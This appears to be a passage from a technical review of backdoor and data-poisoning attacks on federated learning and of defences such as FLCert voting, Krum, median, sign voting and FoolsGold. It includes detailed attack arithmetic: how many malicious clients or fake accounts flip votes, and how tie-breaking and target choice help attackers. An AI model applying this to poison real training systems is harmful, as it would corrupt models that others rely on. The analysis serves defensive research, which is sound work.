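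Votes this divided are common when each client's data covers only a few classes. In Nakada's test, where each client had 50 training images covering two digits, FLCert's certified accuracy was above 20% with five malicious clients out of 100, but not with six. So for at least 80% of the test images, the honest vote was either already wrong or close enough for six well-placed clients to change, if each could control its group.

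Plurality voting also makes some photos easier to attack than others. An attacker who controls three groups will fail on a clear photo that all the models recognise, but may succeed on a blurry one. The attack success rate can therefore rise gradually with the number of attackers, even though the result for each photo flips at a fixed threshold.

### More groups or better models

Creating more groups, the obvious response to the first table, leaves each model with fewer clients to learn from. An attacker then has to reach more groups, but the voting margin it has to overcome may shrink.

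Dividing the same clients into more groups can reduce protection against attackers if the winning margin becomes a much smaller share of the votes. For example, with 20 groups, 18 models might label a photo "truck" and one might label it "bird". The margin is 17 votes (85%), so the prediction is safe against eight attackers. With 100 groups, the models are much weaker, and 40 might vote "truck" while 30 vote "bird". The margin is then only ten votes (10%), which protects against four or five attackers.

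Cao and colleagues saw this trade-off on MNIST, where FLCert with more groups was less accurate when all clients were honest but could withstand more malicious ones. The random-group version that Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) introduced has a similar trade-off in group size. Larger groups give each model more data but are more likely to include a malicious client. With 20 malicious clients among 1,000, about 4% of all possible groups of two contain an attacker, compared with 18.4% of groups of ten.

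Nakada's team looked for the best number by dividing 100 clients into anywhere from one to 100 groups. Each client had 500 training images of two classes. The score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the number of malicious clients, so 100 points are worth roughly one more malicious client withstood on every test image. These are FLCert's averages over six runs:

| Groups | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
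|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 40 |
| 5 | 221 | 167 |
| 10 | 335 | 255 |
| 14 | 403 | 300 |
| 20 | 413 | 301 |
| 25 | 372 | 276 |
| 50 | 245 | 207 |
| 80 | 95 | 73 |
| 100 | 19 | 18 |

Twenty groups scored best on both datasets, though 14 did almost as well on Fashion-MNIST. With 100 groups, the score was lower than with a single model. Each group then consisted of one client, whose model was trained on only two digits. For any given digit, 20 of the 100 models had been trained on it, and the other 80 had to give a wrong answer. If those 80 votes were concentrated on a few digits, one of those digits could get as many votes as the correct one, or more.

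The best number of groups depends on the data. When each client held only two digits, twenty groups of five clients worked well, because there were five pairs of digits and a group of five could in principle cover them all. In Cao's experiments, clients had a broader mix of data, and even 500 groups of two gave useful guarantees.

The best number of groups also depends on the number of attackers, which the operator can't know in advance. Nakada and colleagues note that 20 groups did not give FLCert its highest certified accuracy at every number of malicious clients. An operator who expects one attacker can use fewer groups and get more accurate models than one who expects eight.

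### Small federations and empty groups

A federation of hospitals or companies may have only a few dozen clients, which leaves little room for this trade-off. Cao and colleagues tested a federation of 30 clients, each a person whose phone recorded their movements. The models had to recognise six activities, such as walking or lying down, and the server formed 15 groups of clients.

The random-group version couldn't certify any prediction against even one malicious client, because 15 models are too small a sample. The same was true of 20 models on CIFAR-10.

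About 26 unanimous models would be enough to certify a prediction against one malicious client out of 30. Cao and colleagues trained 500 models, each on a random pair of clients, which kept certified accuracy above zero for up to eight malicious clients. Eight is the most this set-up could certify against, even if all 500 models agreed on every example. Training so many models greatly increased the work, because each client belonged to about 33 groups on average.

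Disjoint groups avoid the estimate, but a small federation still has few votes. If 15 groups would otherwise vote unanimously, eight malicious clients, each in a different group, are enough to overturn the result. Eight clients are a large share of a 30-client federation (27%), but a few organisations may control them all.

Another problem with hashing is that it leaves some groups empty when there are few clients per group. With 1,000 clients and 500 groups, about 68 groups (13.5%) will be empty, and the consequences depend on what the server does with them.

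If empty groups don't vote, about 432 votes remain, so overturning a unanimous vote takes 217 well-placed attackers instead of 251. Even fewer could be enough if empty groups vote with the untrained model that every group starts from. Cao and colleagues use the same random seed for every group, so the untrained models are probably identical and would all predict the same label. If 68 untrained models predict "bird" and the other 432 models predict "truck", 183 well-placed attackers are enough to make "bird" win.

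About 27% of the 500 groups would contain only one client, and a malicious client has a 13.5% chance of being alone in its group. If it is alone, it trains the group's model with no honest client to dilute its updates, so mislabelled photos are enough to plant a backdoor. Nakada's method of first giving each group one client prevents empty groups but not groups of one.

### Fake accounts and leaking groups

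The vote is safe only if each malicious client can affect only one group, and always the same one. FLCert's fixed user IDs keep clients from switching groups, but they don't stop an attacker from opening more accounts.

An attacker with fake accounts doesn't need to control which groups they join. If accounts are assigned to groups at random, the attacker needs an average of about 15 registrations to have an account in 11 of 20 groups, and about 348 to have one in 251 of 500. Adding groups raises the attacker's cost only by the price of the extra accounts. If accounts are free and unlimited, no number of groups is enough to prevent the attack.

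Keeping the grouping secret wouldn't help much either. Clients in the same group receive the same model from the server, so an attacker can tell which of its clients share a group by comparing the models they receive.

One advantage of grouping clients by a random hash of a fixed ID is that a malicious client can't tailor its update to influence which group it joins. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if the server grouped clients by comparing their updates, for instance to give each group a good mix of data.

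Some designs connect the groups on purpose. Mazetto and Zarpelão (2026), in *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, combine random groups, a vote and a step in which clients choose between models. One round works like this:

1. Every client trains its current model on its own data and sends the result to the server.
2. The server averages the results within each group and sends all the group models to all the clients.
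3. Each client tests them on its own validation data and continues training from the one that scores best.

At the end of training, all the group models vote. Clients can belong to several groups, so an attacker may influence several votes directly. The third step also lets the attacker influence the rest, because clients in other groups that choose a poisoned model carry it into their own groups' averages in the next round. A single attacker could therefore, in principle, affect every vote. This spread between groups violates an assumption of FLCert's proof, that a group without malicious clients produces the same model whatever happens in other groups.

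Mazetto and Zarpelão argue that their system is resilient as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, because honest models will outvote the others. But each vote comes from a model trained by a group of clients, so the condition should be that fewer than half of the models are malicious. With 50 clients and groups of about three, each client joins any given group with probability 3/50. Twelve malicious clients (24%) are enough to put at least one attacker in half of the groups on average. With groups of about five, seven malicious clients are enough. If one attacker can turn a group's model malicious, the honest models can lose their majority long before half of the clients are malicious.

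Their experimental results look much better than that. On MNIST, with attackers who relabelled all their images as "0", the overall F1 score (the same as accuracy for this kind of task) stayed above 0.8 even when 90% of the clients were malicious. Honest groups can't have achieved this by outvoting the others, because with 15 groups of about three clients, fewer than one group on average would have contained only honest clients. The selection step is a more likely reason. In these runs, the attackers apparently chose the best-scoring model each round, as honest clients did. When attackers chose the worst model instead, performance stayed stable only until about half of the clients were malicious.

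All four attacks in the paper are meant to make the model worse in general, and none plants a backdoor. Clients choose models by their accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Mazetto and Zarpelão expect poisoned models to score badly. But a good backdoor leaves that accuracy almost unchanged, so honest clients could choose a backdoored model and spread it to other groups. The selection step might therefore make a backdoor more dangerous, although nobody seems to have tested this. Mazetto and Zarpelão acknowledge that well-distributed attackers can influence several models.

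### Why rivals don't add up

Every attack described so far relies on the captured groups voting for the same class on the same photo. Independent attackers can't count on this, because one attacker's patch activates the backdoor only in the groups that attacker has captured. The model in a rival's group has learned to respond to a different patch, so it should still classify the photo as "truck".

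Take 12 malicious clients in 12 of the 20 groups, with honest models that all recognise the truck:

| Who controls the 12 clients | Votes on a truck with one attacker's patch | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker | 12 bird, 8 truck | bird |
| Two attackers with six clients each | 6 bird, 14 truck | truck |
| Four attackers with three clients each | 3 bird, 17 truck | truck |
| Twelve attackers with one client each | 1 bird, 19 truck | truck |

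Even if all 12 attackers choose "bird" as their target class, each backdoor still needs its own patch, unless the patches are similar enough to activate one another's backdoors. To combine their votes, the attackers would have to agree on a trigger or put several patches on the same photo.

Grouping also reduces conflict between rival attackers. In a single model, their backdoors can overwrite each other, as Li's experiments showed. With 500 groups, eight independent attackers have about a 95% chance of all landing in different groups, where they can't interfere with each other. Each may then have a perfectly working backdoor in its group's model, but that model has only one vote out of 500, so the backdoor almost never affects the result. With 20 groups, the chance that all eight are separated drops to about 20%, so some of them will usually compete inside the same model.

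Rivals can still help each other by accident. A group model that has learned to respond to one strange patch may also misread others. Suppose that "truck" has seven votes and "bird" three, as in the blurry photo above, and that the attacker with the "bird" patch captures two groups that voted "truck". The vote is tied at five each. If a group model poisoned by a rival reacts to the "bird" patch by switching from "truck" to "ship", "truck" drops to four and "bird" wins. The rival gains nothing, because "ship" still loses.

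It is unknown how often that would happen, because no published experiment appears to have tested independent attackers against a vote over group models. Nguyen and colleagues tested their defences only on a single model. Datta and colleagues trained several models but did not combine their answers by vote.

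## Why are some target classes easier to reach than others?

The choice of target class may affect how easily a model learns the attacker's answer from poisoned photos, though the evidence is mixed. It also determines how many group models the attacker has to compromise to win a vote. This second effect follows from simple arithmetic.

### Sharing a target with other attackers

Datta and colleagues tested whether attackers who poison the same pool of data do better with one target class or with several. All the attackers first aimed at "2" on MNIST or "bird" on CIFAR-10. Then each got a class of its own, except that the second attacker kept the original one. These are the attack success rates, in the same order of attackers throughout:

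| Test | Same target class | Different target classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two attackers | 45.0%, 53.3% | 26.7%, 33.3% |
| MNIST, four attackers | 22.5%, 21.7%, 25.0%, 23.3% | 14.2%, 26.7%, 11.7%, 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, two attackers | 48.3%, 56.7% | 32.6%, 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, four attackers | 53.3%, 46.7%, 45.0%, 48.9% | 15.5%, 14.8%, 24.5%, 24.0% |

Eleven of the twelve success rates fell when the targets differed. The second of the four MNIST attackers saw its rate rise by 5 points, and the fourth attacker's rate fell by less than 2 points.

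The second attacker is the most informative because only its rivals' targets changed. It still lost 14 to 32 points in three of the four tests, so the decline can't come only from the new classes being harder to reach.

Giving attackers separate targets mostly hurt them. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation for infighting, that triggers activating the same neurons conflict only if their targets differ. It fits less well with Datta and colleagues' argument that attackers with the same target dilute one another's triggers because the model has to associate several patterns with one class. If that were so, separate targets should have helped.

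The size of the effect is very uncertain. In other runs in the same paper, four attackers who all aimed at "bird" with the same poisoning rate scored only 11.6% to 14.1%, compared with 45.0% to 53.3% in the table. This gap is larger than the one between shared and separate targets, even though the two sets of runs appear to differ only in their randomly drawn triggers and other chance factors.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), a more recent benchmark, found the same pattern in systems where participants hold different information about the same people or objects, as a bank and a shop might about their common customers. On the one dataset used for this test, two attackers with the same target did substantially better than a lone attacker, and two with conflicting targets did worse. Every prediction in such a system draws on both attackers' data,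 so both triggers can appear on the same example. Independent attackers in ordinary federated learning usually put their triggers on separate photos, which may make the conflict milder.

### Does it help if two classes look alike?

Making a model mistake a dog for a cat seems easier than making it mistake an airplane for a bird. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack based on this intuition, in which the attacker picks the target class whose features are closest to those of the class under attack.

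Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested pairs of classes that a clean model confuses often, sometimes or rarely. Their attack has no trigger. Each malicious client relabels all its photos of one class, such as dogs, as another, such as cats, so that the global model mistakes ordinary dogs for cats. The clients tamper only with their data. This kind of label flipping is still a standard threat model. *GShield* (2025), for example, proposes a defence against it.

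The system had 50 clients with similar mixes of data, and the server selected five per round for 200 rounds. Tolpegin and colleagues measured how far recall fell, meaning the share of dogs that the model still recognises as dogs. This differs from an attack success rate, because a dog mistaken for a horse also lowers recall. The first three pairs come from CIFAR-10 and the others from Fashion-MNIST:

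| True class → false label | Confused by a clean model, per 1,000 images | Recall lost with 30% malicious clients | Recall lost with 50% malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 48.3 points | 70.5 points |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 36.3 points | 54.7 points |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 49.5 points | 69.2 points |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 40.3 points | 42.0 points |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 28.7 points | 58.9 points |
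| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | 19.9 points | 43.4 points |

A clean model mistook dogs for cats more than ten times as often as it mistook airplanes for birds, yet attacks on these two pairs did about equal damage. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that how often a clean model confuses two classes doesn't necessarily predict how well an attack will work. They add that the airplane-to-bird attack did the most damage on CIFAR-10 in four of the six comparisons they counted.

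Two of those four wins mean little because the model no longer recognised any dogs once 40% of clients were malicious, so the dog attack could not have done more damage at 40% or 50%. Recall loss also leaves out the dogs that a clean model already gets wrong. With 30% malicious clients, the model still recognised about 20% of dogs and roughly a third of airplanes, so the dog attack was ahead when judged by remaining recall.

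The class pairs are hard to rank when fewer clients are malicious. With 10% malicious clients, one set of results shows losses of 10.2 points for airplanes, 6.0 for automobiles and 7.9 for dogs. Another set, apparently from the same setting, shows losses between 6.1 and 6.3 for all three. The number of attackers mattered more than the pair of classes. For instance, the trouser attack reduced recall by only 2.4 points with 20% malicious clients but by 40.3 points with 30%.

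Honest clients quickly repaired much of the damage. In the coat attack, final recall was 51.5% when a malicious client took part in the last round and 89.6% when none did. Every honest client's data included correctly labelled coats, so almost any honest round trained the model to recognise coats again.

### Who holds the affected inputs

An attacker meets less resistance if few honest clients have the inputs it wants the model to misclassify. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea. Its attackers collected photos of airplanes painted in Southwest Airlines colours, a kind of airplane that doesn't appear in CIFAR-10, and labelled them "truck". The airplanes' unusual look serves as the trigger, so the attackers added no patch.

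Wang and colleagues then varied how many of these rare examples went to honest clients, with correct labels. The attackers held all of the examples in one version, half in another and a tenth in the third. On all five tasks, which included images, handwritten digits and text, the attack became weaker as honest clients held more of the examples, but it was still relatively strong with an even split.

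One of these tasks closely resembles the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier. It has the same number of clients, and the attackers also try to make the model read 7s as 1s. In Sun's experiment, honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the target 7s, and limiting the length of updates largely stopped the attack. Wang's attackers used 7s from old Swedish church records, which no honest client had, and a limit on update length did not stop them. The comparison isn't exact, because the limits and attack methods may have differed, but the target class was the same in both experiments and so can't explain the different results.

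The toy model of backdoor strength illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose 4 of 100 clients are attackers. We assume, with invented rates, that an honest client weakens the backdoor by 1% when it trains if it has none of the affected inputs, and by 21% if it has them with correct labels.

| Honest clients that hold the affected inputs | Average wear per honest client | Average backdoor strength |
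|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 11% | 0.27 |
| All | 21% | 0.17 |

A backdoor that needs a strength of 0.40 works in the first two rows and fails in the others. Non-IID data makes the first two rows more likely, because fewer clients have examples of a given class. If only ten of 100 clients have photos of trucks and the server selects ten clients at random per round, about a third of rounds include no client with trucks.

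The argument is weaker when the trigger is a patch. No honest client has images of trucks with the patch, whatever its mix of classes, and training on clean truck images counteracts the backdoor only indirectly, by strengthening the link between a truck's normal features and the label "truck".

### Common classes as targets

How common the target class is in the training data may also matter, because a classifier learns to favor common classes. If the data contain ten times as many birds as ships, a well-calibrated classifier adds ln 10, or about 2.3 points, to the bird score relative to the ship score. Suppose a truck looks equally unlike both, and a patch has to add 5 points to make the model answer "ship". Then 2.7 points are enough for "bird".

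The 2026 benchmark on vertical federated learning has the most recent class-by-class measurements. On the Satellite dataset, almost every attack had its highest success rate when it targeted the most common class. The gap widened when an attack planted backdoors for several classes at once. One attack then succeeded 100% of the time on the most common class and failed completely on all the others. One defence pushed attack success below 10% for three classes but raised it for the most common one.

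Some of this advantage may arise because models tend to predict the most common class when they are uncertain. Even without a backdoor, a model would therefore show a higher "success rate" when that class is the target. The benchmark's main comparison gives no attack success rates for unattacked models, so readers can't subtract this effect. Single measurements can also mislead. On another dataset, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive passes over the training data, then returned to 100% two passes later.

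### Was it the trigger or the class?

Many experiments with several attackers can't show which target classes are easier to reach, because they change the trigger along with the class. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, gave each attacker its own trigger and target class. The attacker with the vertical line did far worse than the other seven. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the line's shape, but the attacker's target class could equally be responsible.

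Rotating the targets would show whether the trigger or the target class causes the failure. With eight triggers and eight classes, eight runs are enough to pair each trigger with each class once. The trigger would be the cause if the vertical line failed with every class, and the class would be the cause if each trigger failed only when aimed at that class.

When a backdoor is strong, the choice of target class may hardly matter. The *BadNets* experiments, which used centralised training, tried one trigger on all 90 pairs of digits and succeeded almost every time. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which wasn't federated either, reports a similar result for image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to each pixel. It attacked the class "car" with different targets, and for every target more than 91% of the poisoned samples received the wrong class. Differences between target classes are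 hard to see when nearly every attack succeeds. They could be larger for the weak, diluted backdoors that a few data-poisoning clients can plant.

### How many votes each target needs

Voting adds a cost that depends directly on the target class. In the earlier example, 20 honest group models classified a photo of a truck, and 12 voted "truck", six "bird" and two "cat". Each captured "truck" group narrows the target's gap to "truck" by two votes:

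| Target class | Honest votes | Groups needed if the target wins ties | Groups needed if it loses ties | Groups needed on average if captured at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Cat | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Any other class | 0 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |

An attacker that wants "ship" therefore needs about twice as many well-placed clients as one that wants "bird".

The last column gives the point where the target ties with "truck" on average. This point is higher because a random group may not have voted "truck" originally. The difference between targets is also smaller in this column, because an attacker who wants "bird" wastes some captures on groups that already voted "bird", while one who wants "ship" wastes none.

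Six attackers aiming at "ship" produce a three-way tie of 6–6–6 between "truck", "bird" and "ship", so the target must win the tie against both other classes. A third class can also increase the number of groups the attacker needs to capture. Suppose the honest vote is eight for "truck", seven for "bird" and five for "cat". Capturing four "truck" groups for "ship" leaves "truck" and "ship" at four each, but "bird" wins with seven. The attacker has to take votes from both "truck" and "bird", and needs six groups to win outright.

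The certified security level compares the winner with the runner-up, so it covers only the easiest target. In the 12–6–2 example, that level is two or three malicious clients. If the attacker's target is "ship", the same reasoning shows that five clients are never enough, and six are enough only if "ship" wins the three-way tie. The operator could calculate a separate level for each wrong answer and might find, for example, that a stop sign is better protected against being misclassified as a speed limit sign than as a yield sign.

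### Ties favour low-numbered classes

The vote needs a deterministic rule for breaking ties. Cao and colleagues point out that picking a winner at random would invalidate the guarantee for disjoint groups, which is itself deterministic. Any deterministic rule would work, and theirs picks the tied class with the smallest index.

The order of the classes is arbitrary, but it affects security. In the usual numbering of CIFAR-10, airplane is 0, bird is 2 and truck is 9. "Truck" therefore loses every tie, and three attackers are enough to change the prediction in the example from "truck" to "bird". If the votes were reversed, with 12 for "bird" and six for "truck", it would take four. "Airplane" wins every tie, which helps the attacker when it is the target and the defender when it is the true class.

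Six attackers who all vote "ship" produce a three-way tie that goes to "bird", because bird has the smallest index of the three. The attackers have changed the prediction, but to a class they didn't choose. Six attackers aiming at "airplane" would have succeeded.

The tie-breaking rule changes the number of groups the attacker needs by at most one, and only when an exact tie is possible. Needing one fewer group makes a large difference when the attacker would otherwise need four, but little difference when it would need 251.

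Cao's and Nakada's backdoor tests both targeted class 0, which wins every tie, so the measured success rates may be slightly higher than they would be for other classes. The difference is probably tiny with hundreds of groups, as in Cao's tests, but it could be noticeable with Nakada's 20 groups.

### Classes that honest models already confuse

In a vote, a mistake by an honest model can help an attacker as much as a captured group. If all 20 models recognise the truck, the attacker needs to capture 10 or 11 groups to make "bird" win. If six of them mistake the truck for a bird without any attack, the vote starts at 14 to 6, and the attacker needs only four or five.

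Confusion between two classes predicted little about the damage Tolpegin and colleagues measured in training, but it directly reduces the number of groups an attacker must capture to change a vote. Their clean model recognised about 70% of dogs and mistook 20% for cats. If 20 group models voted in those proportions on a typical dog, "dog" would get 14 votes and "cat" four. Capturing five groups that would have voted "dog" would tie the vote at nine each, and "cat" would win because it has the smaller index. The model recognised about 82% of airplanes and mistook fewer than 2% for birds. A typical airplane would get about 16 votes for "airplane" and none for "bird", so the attacker would need nine groups, nearly twice as many, although the two attacks did similar damage in training.

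Real votes won't match these averages, because models tend to make mistakes on the same difficult photos. Most photos of dogs might get 18 or 20 correct votes, while a few photos of small, pointy-eared dogs get more votes for "cat" than for "dog".

Uneven data can make such confusion common. Suppose only 13 of 20 groups include a client with photos of trucks. The other seven models have never learned the class, so they will probably answer with a similar one, such as "automobile". If all seven do, the vote starts at 13 to 7, and three or four attackers are enough to make "automobile" win. A class that few groups have seen tends to be harder to reach as a target, because models rarely give an answer they haven't been trained on, but fewer attackers are needed to get its own images misclassified.

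The easiest target class also depends on which photos carry the trigger. "Cat" may be the second-highest-scoring class for most dogs but for hardly any trucks or airplanes. An attacker who only wants to disguise dogs can choose the class that honest models most often mistake them for. If the attacker wants a single patch to work on every photo, most photos will be harder to push into the target class, whichever class the attacker picks.

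## Does voting on training updates, or filtering them, work better?

A server that trains a single shared model can vote earlier, on the updates that clients send in each round. Some rules combine the updates one parameter at a time, so a minority of clients can't change the result much. Others compare whole updates and discard or shrink the suspicious ones. In a recent test under common conditions, a filter called Krum stopped ordinary patch backdoors far better than the median or the trimmed mean. But an attacker who knows the rule can beat most of these defences with one or two clients out of 20. None of the defences has a proof of how the model will classify a photo with a patch.

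### Replacing the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates withstands even one Byzantine client, meaning a client that may send anything. FedAvg is a weighted sum, so one large enough update can move its result anywhere.

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the median of the changes that the clients propose. The trimmed mean, as *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines it, discards an equal share of values from the top and bottom and averages the rest.

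Suppose six honest clients propose changes of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to one parameter, which average to zero. Four attackers want to raise it:

| Rule | Each attacker sends 5 | Each attacker sends 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Trimmed mean, four values removed at each end | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Trimmed mean, three values removed at each end | 1.40 | 0.20 |

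When attackers send enlarged updates, the median cuts the attackers' effect to an eighth. The trimmed mean works equally well if it removes at least as many values at each end as there are attackers, but much worse if the operator expects three attackers and there are four.

The last column is closer to what clients send if they only mislabel photos. Here the attackers' effect is more than twice as large with the median as with the average. The honest clients' disagreements cancel out in the average, but the median moves towards the four values that agree.

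*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves how close these rules come to the right parameters. If a share α of m machines is malicious and each machine holds n examples, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order of:

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The second term is the ordinary error from limited data. With 100 machines, 100 examples each and 10% of the machines malicious, both terms equal 0.01. The median needs weaker assumptions about the data but adds a term of 1/n. Both results require an honest majority, and the trimmed mean must remove at least a share α of the values at each end.

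The proof also assumes that all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution, which non-IID clients don't. It bounds the error in the parameters rather than in the predictions. A backdoor can fit within a small parameter error because it only has to change the model's predictions on photos with the patch.

### One client, one vote per parameter

*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses an explicit vote. Each client reports only whether each parameter should go up or down, and the server moves the parameter by a fixed step in the winning direction. Enlarging an update has no effect, because every client has one vote per parameter. Each report also takes 1/32 of the usual data.

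They prove that training converges as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The part of the error bound that comes from noise in the clients' estimates is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2α), where α is the malicious share. This factor is 7 with three malicious clients out of seven, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half. In a test on ImageNet, a large photo collection, a network still learned when three of seven machines reversed all their votes, although the learning rate had to be lower to keep training stable.

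The proof covers only attackers that multiply their own honest estimate by numbers chosen before seeing it, such as clients that vote randomly or reverse their votes. It doesn't cover a client that trains on photos with a patch, because that client pushes certain parameters in a consistent direction of its own. Bernstein and colleagues present the method as protection against milder faults, such as network errors. They also prove only that training reaches a point where no small change would improve the model on honest clients' data, and they don't guarantee how good that point is. A backdoored model that does well on that data could be such a point.

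### Why an honest majority can lose

Attackers can decide a majority vote even when 60% of clients are honest. If six honest clients split 3–3 on a parameter and all four attackers vote "up", "up" wins 7–3.

The honest clients are most likely to disagree on the parameters that matter to a backdoor. None of them has photos with the patch, so training on their data has little effect on parameters that mainly respond to it. Their votes on those parameters may be close to random, while the attackers' votes agree.

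The next table shows how often the attackers' direction gets at least six of ten votes. In the middle column, each honest client is equally likely to vote either way. In the last column, each honest client has a 90% chance of voting against the attackers.

| Attackers among ten clients | Honest votes are random | Honest clients mostly oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 63.7% | 0.5% |
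| 3 | 77.3% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 89.1% | 11.4% |

If ten honest clients voted at random, a given direction would win 37.7% of the time, so even one attacker noticeably changes the odds. The attacker's extra wins add up over many parameters and rounds. Attackers with unrelated backdoors would help each other less, because they have no reason to vote the same way on the same parameters.

The median has the same weakness, because it moves the parameter in the direction most values point. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers who send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. Honest clients outnumber attackers 3–2 and two of the three honest values are positive, but the third gives negative values a majority.

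Non-IID data can make a sign vote fail even without an attacker. Suppose one client in ten has photos of trucks, and its update would raise a parameter by 50, while the other nine updates would each lower it by 1. The average change is +4.1, but the vote is 9–1 for lowering the parameter. Bernstein and colleagues use the same numbers to show why their proof must assume that the noise in the estimates is symmetric with a single peak.

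### Choosing the update with the closest neighbours

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. With n clients in a round and up to f of them malicious, it works like this:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them.
3. Use the update with the smallest total and discard the rest.

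An update that lies far from all the others gets a high total, so Krum rejects it. With f attackers among n clients, Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most three attackers among 10 clients and eight among 20. The Multi-Krum variant averages several of the updates with the lowest totals. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step so that the method tolerates any malicious minority, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) continues this theoretical work.

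Tolerating attackers has a specific meaning here. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly adapted Krum and limits the squared distance between the selected update and the honest average. The limit is the average squared distance of honest updates from their own average, multiplied by:

6 × (1 + f / (n − 2f))

This factor is 10.5 with three attackers among ten clients and 18 with four, so the selected update may lie much further from the honest average than a typical honest update does. When clients hold data from different classes, honest updates are far apart, and the limit leaves even more room for a backdoor.

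Selecting one update also removes the dilution that protects an averaged model. If Krum picks an attacker's update, that update alone determines the round.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), Fang, Cao and colleagues designed updates to exploit particular rules, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and substantially raised the resulting models' error rates. *Fall of Empires* proves that Krum can select an update pointing away from the honest average even when the number of attackers is within Krum's limit. In that proof, the attackers know every honest update and keep their own updates close enough to the others to pass as normal. Both papers study attacks meant to damage the model in general and don't measure backdoors, but they show that an honest majority is not enough to make these rules safe.

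### Reversing steps that too few clients support

*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) addresses split votes more directly. For each parameter, the server adds 1 for every client whose update would raise it and subtracts 1 for every client whose update would lower it. If the absolute value of the total reaches a threshold θ, the server takes the usual averaged step. Otherwise it takes the same step in the opposite direction.

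A 7–3 vote gives a total of 4, which is below θ = 5, so the server reverses the step and moves the parameter in the direction the attackers voted against. If one of the three opposing honest clients sides with the attackers instead, the vote is 8–2, the total is 6, and the step goes through. If honest clients voted at random, the attackers' step would go through on about 34% of such parameters, and the server would reverse the rest.

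The threshold has to be high enough that the attackers can't reach it alone and low enough that the honest clients can. Ozdayi and colleagues therefore set it between a + 1 and K − a, where K is the number of clients and a is the number of malicious ones. With ten clients, the range is 4 to 7 for three attackers and 5 to 6 for four. With five attackers, the lower bound (6) exceeds the upper bound (5), so no threshold works once half of the clients are malicious.

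That upper limit does not account for attackers voting against the honest clients on ordinary parameters. If six honest clients all vote "up" and four attackers vote "down", the total is only 2, and the server reverses a step that every honest client supported. To prevent this, K − 2a must be at least a + 1, so fewer than a third of the clients can be malicious. The risk comes mainly from attackers who want to sabotage the main task, since backdoor attackers usually want it to keep working.

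The experiments are unusually relevant to data poisoning, because in the main tests the attackers only altered their own images and did not enlarge their updates. They put a small plus sign on sandals and labelled them as sneakers. With 40 clients and IID data from Fashion-MNIST, the results were:

| Malicious clients | Attack success with FedAvg | Attack success with the defence | Clean accuracy with the defence |
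|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.6% | 0% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 0% | 86.6% |
| 40% | 99.8% | 0% | 82.5% |

FedAvg's clean accuracy stayed at about 93%, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by roughly 10 points with 40% malicious clients. Ozdayi and colleagues note that they may have set the thresholds higher than necessary. With 10% malicious clients, the drop was only half a point. In that test, the median, a sign vote and FoolsGold (a filter described below) all left the attack success rate at 100%.

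Choosing the threshold is harder with non-IID data. In one test on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with about three attackers per round, the server switched the defence on late in training. With θ = 7, attack success fell from 99% to 2% but climbed back to 45% by the end. With θ = 8, attack success ended at 1.4%, but clean accuracy was 93.4%, down from more than 97% before the defence. An operator who doesn't know the number of attackers could easily pick the wrong threshold.

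The paper's convergence proof also leaves this question open. It holds only if each parameter misses the threshold less than a quarter of the time, which is doubtful when honest clients disagree a lot. It also covers only the main task, not whether a backdoor survives.

One practical advantage of the method is that it could in principle use secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the votes and the sum of the updates, whereas Krum and the median need individual values. But the protocol would have to check that every hidden vote is +1 or −1, because otherwise a client could submit a vote of 1,000 and count as a thousand clients.

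### Penalising clients that look alike

FoolsGold, from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), takes the opposite approach to Krum by penalizing updates that are too similar. Sybils are fake accounts under one person's control. The server measures the angle between clients' updates and gives less weight to clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction. Two identical updates both get a weight of zero.

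The method requires no estimate of the number of attackers, and the paper reports that it works even when fake accounts outnumber honest clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes two further parts of the design. A "pardoning" step reduces the number of honest clients penalised by mistake, and the server rescales the scores so that the highest is 1, on the assumption that at least one client is honest.

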